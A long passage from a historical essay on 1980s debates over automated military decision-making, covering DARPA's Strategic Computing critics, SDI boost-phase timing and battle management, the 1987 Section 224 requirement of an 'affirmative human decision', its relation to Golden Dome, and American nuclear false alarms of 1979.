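3. AI does not cure the problem. People handle surprises with common sense, which draws on background knowledge that nobody can list in advance. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The expert systems of the time lacked "the common sense of even a small child".
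4. Testing cannot reveal every dangerous fault, because no armed force can stage a nuclear war to try out its software.
5. Politicians and the public will trust the machines anyway. When researchers fail to give a program "understanding", they tend to redefine the word to fit what the program does, and outsiders then take the claim literally.

They concluded that governments should not let computers make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They did not object to AI research or to military projects as such. They also did not claim that people would do better under the same pressure, and wrote that there might be no way to decide reliably "with computers or with humans". A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore not have satisfied them. They wanted governments to settle the political conflict that had created the need for split-second decisions.

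These computer scientists valued human judgment mainly as a check on false alarms. American missile-warning systems had reacted to a rising moon, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape loaded by mistake. People had caught these errors, and so far there had "always been enough time for them to intervene". A faster war would leave too little time to intervene, even if the same people stayed at their posts.

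DARPA's planners accepted the first two steps, so the dispute was about the other three. Tucker blamed the common-sense problem on software built from hand-written rules. David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, told him that in about 30 years people would probably regard rule-based expert systems as a dead end. AI researchers later turned mostly to programs that learn from examples, which do not need a programmer to list every case. The 1985 argument does not automatically apply to those programs, because a critic would have to show separately that they fail in unfamiliar situations. The limit was real for the software DARPA planned to use, but Ornstein and his colleagues had not shown that it was permanent.

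Tucker illustrated the limits of testing with the Space Shuttle, whose computers were among the most thoroughly tested in the world but failed in the last seconds of the countdown on two successive launch attempts in 1984. Training has similar limits, since officers cannot fully rehearse for a nuclear crisis. But an inexperienced officer with an hour to spare can consult a colleague, while a program that fires within seconds leaves no time for anyone to notice its mistake. Borning (1987), writing about computers in nuclear command, argued that a reliable system must do what its designers "should have intended" as well as keep running. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because designers who overlook a case in the program will probably overlook it again in the tests.

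The critics' claims about what the planners intended were less well supported. Their best evidence was a passage in which the planners expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in a defence against nuclear missiles. But the planners gave this as an extreme example of what worried commanders, and none of the three projects involved missile defence. Tucker was more careful about the Navy's battle management system, noting that the plan did not specify how autonomous the system would be.

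### The replies

In early 1984 DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, told the House Armed Services Committee that the new machines would "aid humans in controlling the operation of complex military systems". They might also predict the results of different courses of action, freeing commanders to concentrate on larger questions. Pentagon officials told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". A trade newspaper reported both remarks, and Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied the report to an online discussion group with critical comments.

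The officials did not promise in either remark that a person would approve each shot. A "collaborator" could be a computer that recommends a target, or one that fires unless an officer stops it. The officials described a human role that they could have reduced later without breaking any commitment.

Cooper had a harder time in the Senate that April, when he appeared with George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, and General James Abrahamson, who ran the new missile-defence programme. They acknowledged that lasers in space would have to hit Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while the engines burn. The White House might have no time to decide, and a computer might have to do it instead. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president. "I certainly haven't," Keyworth answered. Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the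 president made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper interrupted.

The interruption is poor evidence of what Cooper believed, though Ornstein and his colleagues took it as proof that officials thought computers could correct human judgment. Roland and Shiman report that Cooper privately shared the senators' distrust of the missile-defence programme but defended it out of loyalty, and grew irritated as they pressed him. The panel's statement about timing deserves more weight, because it damaged the officials' case before the senators who would vote on the money.

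Support for Strategic Computing was broad among computer scientists, including some of the critics' colleagues at Xerox. Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985, called the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled, with some problems of definition, "but basically sound". Roland and Shiman give a more practical reason for the support. The money was new, so nobody had to give up an existing grant, and researchers who doubted DARPA's claims regarded them as DARPA's problem. When Newman complained that the programme aimed its research specifically at weapons, the moderator of the discussion group replied that earlier research with military aims had still proved useful to civilian industry. This was a fair answer about research funding, but it did not address who would make decisions in a fast war.

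Jonathan Jacky reviewed the debate in a chapter of the 1987 book *Computers in Battle*. He later wrote in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the chapter reported the "blustering responses" of Pentagon advocates and the "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" of their allies in computer science. The charge of bluster fits Cooper's performance in the Senate. Jacky was a committed opponent, though, and his charge against the computer scientists is too sweeping, since Stefik's warning about the schedule was a real criticism and proved correct.

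The Pentagon's outside advisers on the Defense Science Board endorsed DARPA's choice of projects in December 1984, but two members of the panel dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped design SAGE, and Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, both doubted that AI was ready. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Brooks feared that the plan would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe. Neither tried to stop the programme, and their dissent appeared deep in a report on a decision DARPA had already made.

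CPSR's objections may even have helped Cooper. Roland and Shiman found that the objections raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where officers, like CPSR, expected it to produce fighting machines, but were pleased by the prospect.

### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

Phil Lemmons, editor in chief of the computer magazine *Byte*, objected to the phrase "autonomous weapons" because he thought it shifted blame from people to machines. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility* (Lemmons, 1985) compared an unmanned tank to a concealed pit of sharpened stakes. Lemmons argued that just as the man who dug the pit is responsible for whoever falls in, the individuals who decide to deploy an autonomous weapon must bear responsibility for everything it does. He took no position on whether anyone should build such weapons.

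Lemmons's rule makes clear who is to blame, but it does not require human control. The man who digs the pit may be miles away when someone falls in, so he has no more control over what happens than the crew that lays a naval mine. A government could follow the rule and still field weapons that nobody can stop. Tucker worried that leaders who could pass decisions to "intelligent" computers might find it easier to start a war and feel less responsible for it. Lemmons would presumably have replied that this is why the law should hold them to account.

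In 1987, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, taught an undergraduate course on military computing and its limits, which they described in *Computing, research, and war*. One student admitted having had no idea how much new technology mattered to the military. The researchers thought computer scientists could responsibly accept military money, though some were justified in refusing it. They called for open debate and complained that academics who studied such questions had trouble getting jobs and promotions.

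### The argument from speed

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people could lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. He told Tucker that it is hard to separate giving advice from making decisions, "especially when things are happening very fast". He doubted that a commander would "think twice" if a computer warned that a missile would arrive in two minutes and suggested pressing button 3. The weapon would still need a person's approval, so a human would formally be in the loop, but that person would add nothing to the computer's choice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

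An invented example shows how quickly the time can run out. A ship's radar detects a missile at distance *R*, approaching at speed *v*. The computer needs *c* seconds to identify it and recommend a response, and the ship must fire at least *f* seconds before impact. The time left for a person to decide is then:

*T* = *R*/*v* − *c* − *f*

If the missile appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 100 seconds. With *c* at 10 seconds and *f* at 40, the officer has 50 seconds to decide, perhaps enough to check the track and call another ship. If the missile flies twice as fast, it will arrive in 50 seconds, and the officer will have no time to decide because the computer and the ship's weapon take all 50.

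The formula also gives some support to Cooper's claim that the new machines would help people control complex systems. A computer that needs one second instead of ten gives the officer nine more seconds, and a radar with twice the range restores the full 50 seconds. Better machines can therefore protect human control as well as erode it. But the military has to choose to use the added time for the officer's decision, and an enemy with faster missiles can take that time away.

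Both written procedures and officers' behaviour could be used to test the claim that a human role gives way under time pressure. The procedures would support the claim if armed forces dropped the requirement for approval whenever *T* fell close to zero, and count against it if they kept the requirement and accepted that they would sometimes fire too late. To test behaviour, an experimenter could give officers a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and vary the time allowed. Weizenbaum would be right if the officers caught most of the errors in five minutes but approved nearly everything in 20 seconds, and wrong if they caught about as many in either case.

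Evidence on procedures supported the critics, though it came from missile defence. Safeguard's designers had already replaced individual approvals with a single release by the president, and the officials at the Senate hearing expected a space-based defence to give people an even smaller role. There was much less evidence about how people behaved. Weizenbaum's guess was plausible, but DARPA's projects did not test it, because the Pilot's Associate and the carrier system ran too slowly to put their users under real time pressure. The officers who used FRESH, the ship-readiness program, had hours to consider its advice.

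Speed therefore leaves a government with three options. It can drop individual approval, pay for earlier warning, or do without the weapon. The critics were right that dropping approval is the easiest option for a military that fears losing, but they too readily treated it as the only one.

### How the predictions turned out

The critics made or implied several predictions about DARPA's three projects. What the contractors built largely matched the predictions about the technology, but not those about who would hold authority.

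| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The AI software would fall short of its goals | Correct for the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate; too pessimistic about FRESH |
| Unforeseen conditions would cause errors | Correct: shadows, dirt and repair patches confused the land vehicle |
| Engineers would be unable to check the software fully | Correct for the Pilot's Associate, whose own managers reported the problem |
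| The land vehicle would turn into a robot tank | Wrong: DARPA cancelled it while it was still an unarmed research vehicle |
| Machines would largely replace people in critical decisions | Wrong for all three projects |

The two wrong predictions failed partly because the others were right that the software was unreliable, which made it unfit to control a gun. The projects therefore provide little evidence of what the services would have done with software that worked. The Infantry School's plans for an anti-tank robot and DARPA's "smart weapons" project gave the critics reason for their fear, even though they were wrong about which vehicle to fear.

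They also paid little attention to modest tools such as FRESH. In *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a reviewer of the programme's history thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, and noted that after about 1990 the programme disappeared into a federal effort on supercomputers and networks, which had little to do with machine intelligence. Brooks best foresaw how the hardware would develop. He had urged the Pentagon to back powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving, and Roland and Shiman credit him with spotting an important trend that DARPA missed.

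Many critics also believed that Strategic Computing was a cover for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars". Cooper had named both, and both began in 1983. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes a 1988 paper by Chris Hables Gray, who called the software for managing a missile defence "conceptually (though not administratively)" part of Strategic Computing. Cooper had separated the two administratively by handing as much of DARPA's missile-defence research as he could to another Pentagon office, partly because he did not expect it to succeed in his lifetime. DARPA was therefore no longer responsible for the one case in which officials openly expected a computer to make the decision to fire.

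## 1983 to 1988: Missile defence and the law requiring a human decision

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on stopping nuclear missiles in flight. President Reagan announced its aim in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and a new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it. Some of its designs called for satellites that would start shooting at Soviet missiles within minutes of launch. Officials conceded to the Senate in April 1984 that a computer might then have to give the order to fire. In December 1987, Congress barred federal agencies from supporting such a defence unless opening fire took an "affirmative human decision". The law required less than its heading suggests, but it was binding, whereas the officials who defended Strategic Computing before Congress had only described the role they expected people to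 play.

### The layers of the defence

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. SDI's planners divided the flight into four phases and hoped to attack in each one, so that every layer of the defence would leave fewer warheads for the next. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by an agency that advised Congress on technology, describes them:

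- **Boost.** The engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere. Satellites would fire small rockets at it, and later versions of the system might use lasers.
- **Post-boost.** The missile's last stage, often called the bus, releases its warheads and decoys. The same satellites would attack the bus.
- **Midcourse.** Warheads and decoys coast through space together. Rockets launched from the ground would try to hit the warheads, after sensors had picked them out from perhaps hundreds of thousands of decoys.
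- **Terminal.** The warheads re-enter the atmosphere, which helps to separate them from the decoys. Fast ground-based rockets would make the last attempt.

The boost phase offered the best targets. Satellites can see a rising missile's hot exhaust, and the missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, so a single hit might remove ten warheads at once. Ten minutes later, the defence would have to find and hit those warheads one at a time.

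The first version of the system would have put hundreds of satellites into low orbit, each carrying about ten interceptors, with thousands more interceptors on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the United States could deploy it between 1995 and 2000, but only on very optimistic assumptions. Even then, it might have stopped between a few and a modest fraction of the warheads in a Soviet attack.

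### How many seconds a person would have

In the boost phase, a person gets whatever time the machines and the interceptor's flight leave over:

*T* = *B* − *d* − *p* − *m* − *R*/*v*

Here *B* is how long the missile's engines burn, *d* is the time needed to detect and confirm a launch, *p* is the time computers need to turn an observation into an order to fire, and *m* is the time messages take to reach a command post and return. The interceptor then flies a distance *R* at speed *v*.

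The Office of Technology Assessment put *p* at 5 to 10 seconds and used an interceptor speed of 8 kilometres a second in its examples. The table below uses that speed and 10 seconds for *p*. The other values are round assumptions: 30 seconds for *d*, 5 seconds for *m*, and burn times of 300 seconds for a large Soviet missile of the 1980s and 100 seconds for the kind of fast-burning missile the Soviet Union could have built in response to SDI.

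| Seconds | Ordinary missile, interceptor 1,000 km away | Ordinary missile, interceptor 2,000 km away | Fast-burning missile, interceptor 1,000 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine burn | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Detection and confirmation | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Computing | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Messages | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Interceptor flight | −125 | −250 | −125 |
| **Left for a person** | **130** | **5** | **−70** |

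These figures are optimistic for the defence because they assume that the interceptor reaches full speed at once and hits the missile in the last second of the burn. Even so, the person has only about two minutes to decide in the best case. In the last column, the interceptor arrives more than a minute too late even if no time is spent on a decision.

The same formula, rearranged, gives the price of a human decision:

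*R* = *v*(*B* − *d* − *p* − *m* − *T*)

Every second a person takes to decide shortens each satellite's reach by 8 kilometres. With no human decision, a satellite could hit an ordinary missile from 2,040 kilometres away. If a commander takes a minute, the reach falls to 1,560 kilometres and the area the satellite covers shrinks by about 40%. The United States would then need roughly 1.7 times as many satellites to keep the same number within range of a launch. So against ordinary missiles, a government could give a person time to decide by paying for more satellites.

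Against fast-burning missiles, an interceptor could reach only 440 kilometres with no human decision and 200 with a decision of 30 seconds. The satellites were to orbit at altitudes of several hundred kilometres, so even one passing directly overhead might be too far away. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States would probably need lasers or other directed-energy weapons once the Soviet Union had faster missiles. A laser beam crosses 2,000 kilometres in less than a hundredth of a second, so its flight time is negligible and 55 seconds remain for deciding and shooting, even if the missile burns for only 100. But each laser would have to destroy many missiles one after another, so its designers would want those seconds for shooting. The office did not expect such weapons before 2005 to 2015, again on very optimistic assumptions.

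Attacking the bus after the engines stopped would not have allowed much more time for a decision either. The bus keeps releasing warheads while the interceptor is on its way, so the defence would have to launch most of these interceptors during the boost phase too, and somebody would have to decide within the same few minutes.

There would also be too little time to approve each shot. If 500 ordinary missiles rose together and an officer had 130 seconds, the officer would have about a quarter of a second for each missile. A person could realistically make only one decision about the whole attack.

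### What the planning documents left to people

SDI's planners came to much the same conclusion. In July 1985 Albert Small and Kathleen Groveston, of the research corporation MITRE, produced a framework that divided a missile-defence battle into standard functions, such as tracking objects, choosing targets and launching weapons. Another function was authorizing firing, which in the boost phase the battle managers would do on direction from higher authority if they could get it, or "as pre-authorized if not". The Office of Technology Assessment drew heavily on the framework three years later.

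In the office's own example, if three or more missiles rose within a minute, the computers in orbit would order interceptors to launch on detecting the fourth. Such a rule would offer some protection against firing at a single space rocket or test launch, but not against a fault that made four missiles appear on the sensors at once. If the link to the ground had failed, the only human decision would be the earlier one to approve the rule.

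In the office's examples, computers choose every target for the rest of the battle. One computer assigns interceptor number 7888 to missile number 754, sends the interceptor the flight plan and updates its course. Others do the same for the bus, for the warheads in space and for those re-entering the atmosphere. None of the examples includes an officer approving a target.

The office listed four points at which designs then under study would let a person intervene. People could decide:

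1. to move the system from peacetime status to alert;
2. to release the weapons;
3. to switch the computers to a back-up method of calculation;
4. to pick one of several prepared tactics for the terminal phase, after seeing how the earlier phases had gone.

All four concern the system as a whole. Commanders could take minutes or hours over the first, since it would normally come before any launch. In peacetime people could also watch the surveillance data, but only after computers had processed it for display, as SAGE operators had done thirty years earlier. Robert Jarrell (1989), a defender of the programme, likewise described battle management as giving human commanders the means to manage "the overall SDI system".

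The software would also make some weighty choices. Under a tactic called adaptive preferential defence, the system would give up some American sites to save others. The Office of Technology Assessment used an example with 1,000 sites, such as missile silos and command posts. One warhead is heading for each of 500 sites and three for each of the other 500, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

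If interceptors are assigned to warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. Half of the lightly attacked sites survive, but only one in eight of the others, for a total of about 312. If the computers defend the lightly attacked sites first, the first 500 interceptors save all 500 of them. The remaining 500 interceptors, at three per site, save 166 more. The total more than doubles to 666 because the computers deliberately leave the other 334 sites undefended.

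No staff could sort the attack that quickly. People would have to decide beforehand which sites were worth defending and in what order, without knowing which ones the enemy would attack. This resembles preauthorization, except that the permission would be to leave places undefended.

SDI's documents thus combined a single release by a commander with preauthorization in case the commander could not be reached. Safeguard's arrangement was similar, but its commander could also veto a particular shot, which none of the four points provided for.

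### The dispute over the software

A defence that ran automatically after one human decision would depend on its programs working the first time. David Parnas, a software engineering expert, resigned in 1985 from the panel that advised SDIO on computing for battle management because he thought nobody could write such programs. He gave his reasons in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985).

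Parnas began by arguing that software is harder to test than most other engineered products. If a bridge holds under loads of 10 and 20 tonnes, an engineer can safely assume that it will hold under 15, because a small change in load has a small effect. Engineers can't assume this of a program, because one wrong instruction can change everything it does, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make large systems dependable mainly by using them, seeing what fails and fixing it.

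They would not have this remedy in missile defence. They would have to write the software without knowing how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave. As Ornstein and his colleagues had also argued, nobody could test it under realistic wartime conditions, and a real attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas did not expect AI to help, since he considered rule-based programs even less predictable than ordinary ones. He concluded that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its nuclear deterrent, which was the aim of Reagan's proposal.

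The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, reported in December 1985. It agreed that software technology faced hard limits on complexity and reliability, but thought that designers could work within them. It considered it a mistake to design the weapons first and then ask programmers to write software to control them. It wanted engineers to design the battle management together with the rest of the system, and it preferred using small groups of satellites that worked almost independently rather than one central program. Each group would need simpler software, and tests on a few groups would provide evidence about all of them.

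The two sides debated publicly at MIT in October 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT critic of fast computer advice, argued against Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz, a panel member.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the groups of satellites would fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 10% chance of failing in battle. If the failures are independent, about ten groups will fail, and the chance that 90 or more fail together is practically zero. But if every group runs the same program and the 10% is the chance of a mistake in that program, then either all the groups work or all fail. The average number of working groups is 90 in both cases, but in the second there is a 10% chance of no defence at all. Spreading the system out protects it well against broken satellites and enemy attacks, but poorly against an error that all the copies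 share.

Independence also has a drawback because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, missiles and warheads would move from one group's view into another's. The groups would have to pass tracking data to each other, which would bring back some of the complexity that the Eastport group wanted to avoid, or each would have to find and identify everything for itself, which would make its own task harder. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* repeated the case for decentralization in 1989, arguing that smaller programs would be much easier to design and that a centralized network could go dark like a string of Christmas lights.

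Another defence of SDI was that hardware had caused more of the known delays and cost overruns in past programmes than software had. This was an impression drawn from press reports. It also did not answer Parnas's objection, because software delivered on time and within budget can still fail the first time it is used in war.

The Office of Technology Assessment had both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel, along with Charles Zraket, one of the designers of SAGE. The office alone was responsible for its conclusions, which were closer to Parnas's. It found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. It noted that long-distance telephone networks had become highly dependable only after extensive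 use and repair. American programmers' only experience of missile defence was with terminal defence, and adding boost and midcourse defences would probably make the software more complex than any then in existence.

SDIO replied that it could manage the software and test it adequately, and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely. Minuteman is a weak comparison because an offensive missile follows a plan its owner has chosen, while a defence has to respond to whatever the enemy does. Aegis is a better comparison, but the office considered it significantly different from a full missile defence too.

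Press coverage made the finding sound more certain than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The office had written only that the probability of such a failure was large enough to take seriously, and it gave no figure. The United States never deployed the system, so the prediction was never tested in use.

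If the computers report an attack that is not happening, an officer who doubts the report can refuse to release the weapons. This matters even for a defence without nuclear warheads, because its interceptors could destroy a Soviet space rocket or satellite during a crisis. Congress legislated about false alarms of this kind, but Parnas was mostly worried that the software would break down during a real attack, when an officer's approval would not help.

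### What section 224 requires

Section 224, headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making", is a single sentence in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which became law on 4 December 1987 as Public Law 100-180. The act opens another section, on offensive missiles, with a list of findings but gives no reasons for Section 224, so any interpretation has to rest mainly on the section's wording.

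| Wording | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" | Work by any federal agency to develop the command system | How commanders would use a system that already existed |
| "in the boost or post-boost phase" | Attacks on rising missiles and on the bus | Midcourse and terminal defences |
| "would permit" | Any design able to open fire by itself, even if commanders promise not to use that ability | Systems that only recommend firing |
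| "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" | The start of firing, with lasers or interceptors | The shots that follow |
| "affirmative human decision" | A person has to act | When the person decides, and on what information |
| "at an appropriate level of authority" | The person needs suitable authority | Whether that means the president, a general or an officer at a console |

Under Section 224, an agency could not lawfully pay to develop an automatic firing mode, even if a standing order forbade its use. The section has no waiver, although neighbouring sections of the same act allow exceptions. The secretary of defense could lift a ban on foreign contracts by certifying that no American firm could do the work as well for the same price, and the president could transfer SDI technology to the Soviet Union if Congress agreed. However, Section 224 sets no penalty and requires no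 inspection.

The word "affirmative" means that a person must decide to open fire. A human on the loop would not meet this requirement, because the system would fire unless someone stopped it.

A single human decision to release the whole system would probably satisfy the section. It restricts only how the "defenses" as a whole "initiate" fire, and does not mention individual missiles, targets or shots. If a general gave the order to fire and the computers then selected and destroyed 300 missiles, a person would have initiated the fire. A stricter reading that required a decision for every target would have made a boost-phase defence unworkable, given the time budget. Congress could have banned the idea outright, but in the same act it authorized up to $3.6 billion for SDI in a single year.

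The section therefore does not require a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the person would approve the battle as a whole rather than each engagement. It also does not guarantee that the person could make a sensible choice, because it sets no minimum for the time or information they must have.

The section is least clear about when the human decision must be made. A commander's decision to release the weapons after satellites had detected a launch would plainly count. An official might instead approve an automatic firing rule on the day the system entered service. If that approval counted, the section would prohibit nothing, because somebody always decides to switch a weapon on. Courts usually avoid reading a law in a way that makes it pointless.

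The law is less clear about an order given during a crisis but before any missile has left the ground. A general might, for example, order the satellites to fire on any mass launch in the next six hours. That would be a deliberate decision about a real situation, but the wording neither clearly allows nor forbids it. This matters because the 1985 framework relied on preauthorization whenever higher authority was out of reach. It would matter even more with faster missiles. With a burn of 100 seconds, a defence based on interceptors would have almost no time for a decision after launch, so it could comply only if an earlier decision counted.

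The restriction to two phases creates another gap. SDI's planners expected the Soviet Union to attack the satellites, and the Office of Technology Assessment described how the satellites would use the same interceptors to defend themselves. Section 224 concerns defence against "ballistic missile threats", which arguably does not include a weapon climbing towards a satellite. An agency might therefore design satellites that could defend themselves automatically but needed a person's approval to defend the country. The software would have to distinguish the two kinds of rising rocket within seconds.

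Congress applied its rule to the phases when a human decision was hardest to fit in. It left out midcourse, when warheads coast for many minutes and a commander would have the most time to think. A plausible reason is that the boost phase was the only one for which officials had openly discussed letting a computer decide, so legislators would have seen a need for a rule there.

### Whether the law is still in force

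Section 224 is probably still in force, although the official record leaves some doubt. The US Code, the government's compilation of its general and permanent laws, carries the section as a note to a provision on weapons purchases. *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010), the page for that provision, printed section 224 in full. It marked two other sections of the 1987 act as repealed, section 226, on deploying missile defences, in 1996 and section 222, on foreign contracts, in January 2011.

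The more recent version of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* replaces the text with a past-tense summary saying that section 224 "prohibited" such support. It cites no act repealing the section, although it cites one for several other missile-defence provisions that Congress repealed in December 2024. The change of tense looks like an editorial decision to shorten old notes, which would not repeal the law. The editors treated a 2017 provision on boost-phase defence the same way.

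The original wording also suggests that the rule in section 224 is permanent. Section 225 of the 1987 act restricted money for fiscal year 1988 and earlier years, but section 224 names no year. Its operative sentence covers "strategic defense" in general, although its heading names a programme that no longer exists, which could support an argument that the rule has lapsed. Congress also updated at least one neighbouring provision. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up, it amended section 223 so that the limits on sharing technology applied to Russia and the other successor states.

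The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that "no statute currently governs research, development, or deployment" of such weapons, which leaves a Pentagon directive as the national policy in practice. If section 224 is still in force, that statement is slightly too broad, because a satellite that chose and attacked rising missiles by itself would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The same agency's *Defense Primer* gives that definition as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention". The statement is still understandable, since the section covers one narrow kind of weapon, whose usual target is a missile with nobody on board.

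### Golden Dome

Section 224 is relevant again because the United States once more plans to put interceptors in space. In 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer "capable of providing boost-phase defense", subject to funding. The instructions, which the U.S. Code still prints in full, cover contracts, costs and schedules, including a possible live-fire test in fiscal year 2022, but not who would give the order to fire. This omission does not cancel section 224, because the agency can obey both laws by building a layer that waits for a human decision.

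President Trump went further in January 2025 with an executive order for the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome. The programme was to include space-based interceptors to hit missiles in their boost phase. That June, a draft Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) ranked space-based sensors and interceptors among the Defense Department's highest priorities. Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* reported that the compromise defence bill for fiscal year 2026 would write the programme into law, so a later president could not end it by executive order alone.

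That bill became law, and it contains a new rule on who may decide to fire. Federal Budget IQ's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* describes its section 1653 as a ban on private or subscription-based missile interception. In other words, no company may sell the government interceptions as a service. The resulting provision, section 5516 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, also reserves the decision to engage in "kinetic" missile defence, meaning defence with interceptors or projectiles rather than lasers, to federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed forces. It differs from the 1987 rule in several ways:

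| | Section 224 (1987) | Section 5516 (act for fiscal year 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Automatic firing | Private companies making the decision |
| Phases of flight | Boost and post-boost | All |
| Weapons | Anything that directs "damaging or lethal fire" | Kinetic weapons only |
| Decision reserved | Opening fire | Engaging, including "targeting, launch authorization, and engagement" |
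| Who decides | A person at "an appropriate level of authority" | A federal officer, federal employee or member of the armed forces |

Read literally, the new provision is much stronger than the old one. A computer is not an officer, an employee or a soldier, so if only those people may perform "targeting", software may not choose which missile to hit. Every boost-phase design from the 1980s would have broken such a rule. A new design would break it too, because a person facing 500 missiles rising together would still have only a fraction of a second for each.

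The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to accept the literal reading, and it has a good argument against it. Section 5516 relies on the phrase "inherently governmental function", a standard term in contracting law for work that agencies may not hand over to private firms. If the phrase has that meaning here, service members perform the targeting when they operate a government system, even if its software picks the targets. The new provision would then determine who employs the people in charge of Golden Dome, and section 224 would still be the only one of the two written to stop a computer from opening fire.

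The same defence act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on Golden Dome's architecture. Federal Budget IQ's list of the report's contents includes a threat assessment, budgets and test schedules, but not who would release the space-based interceptors or whether that person could do so before a launch.

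## Nuclear warning and launch in the United States and the Soviet Union

In the 1970s and 1980s, both superpowers prepared to fire nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead had landed. An interceptor fired at a false alarm might destroy a satellite or a space rocket, but a nuclear missile would probably start a war, and nobody could call it back. As far as the public record shows, neither country let a computer give the launch order. But the people giving it would have had only minutes to decide, and nearly all their information about the attack would have come from computers.

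### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead explodes. Land-based missiles stand in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a president who waits for proof may lose them. The National Security Archive (2019) published records showing that the option entered the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, though it had critics inside the government.

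According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), infrared satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet intercontinental missile, nearly its whole flight, while early-warning radars in the far north could give about 15. A government that wanted radar to confirm the satellite warning therefore had about 15 minutes to respond. If officers took four minutes to assess the attack and brief the president, and five to send out the order and get the missiles clear of their silos, the president would have about six minutes to decide. The four- and five-minute figures are assumptions, but the result fits the three to seven minutes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, expected the president to have.

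Radar gave only three to seven minutes of warning of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, less than the nine minutes that the work takes in this example. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to report such a launch off Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had in fact detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

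### How American officers sorted the alarms

Four command posts watched for an attack: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland. When a signal looked suspicious, their officers conferred by telephone. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three levels of conference and counted how often each had met since the start of 1979:

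| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

The officers had two independent kinds of evidence, since satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines and radars detect the missile itself. Data from the satellites and one type of radar also went straight to all four posts, so the three besides NORAD did not depend entirely on its computers. This duplication exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

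### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the account calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

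In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent Brzezinski the report in which Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details inconsistent with a real attack, and NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. A threat assessment conference declared the attack false in less than six minutes.

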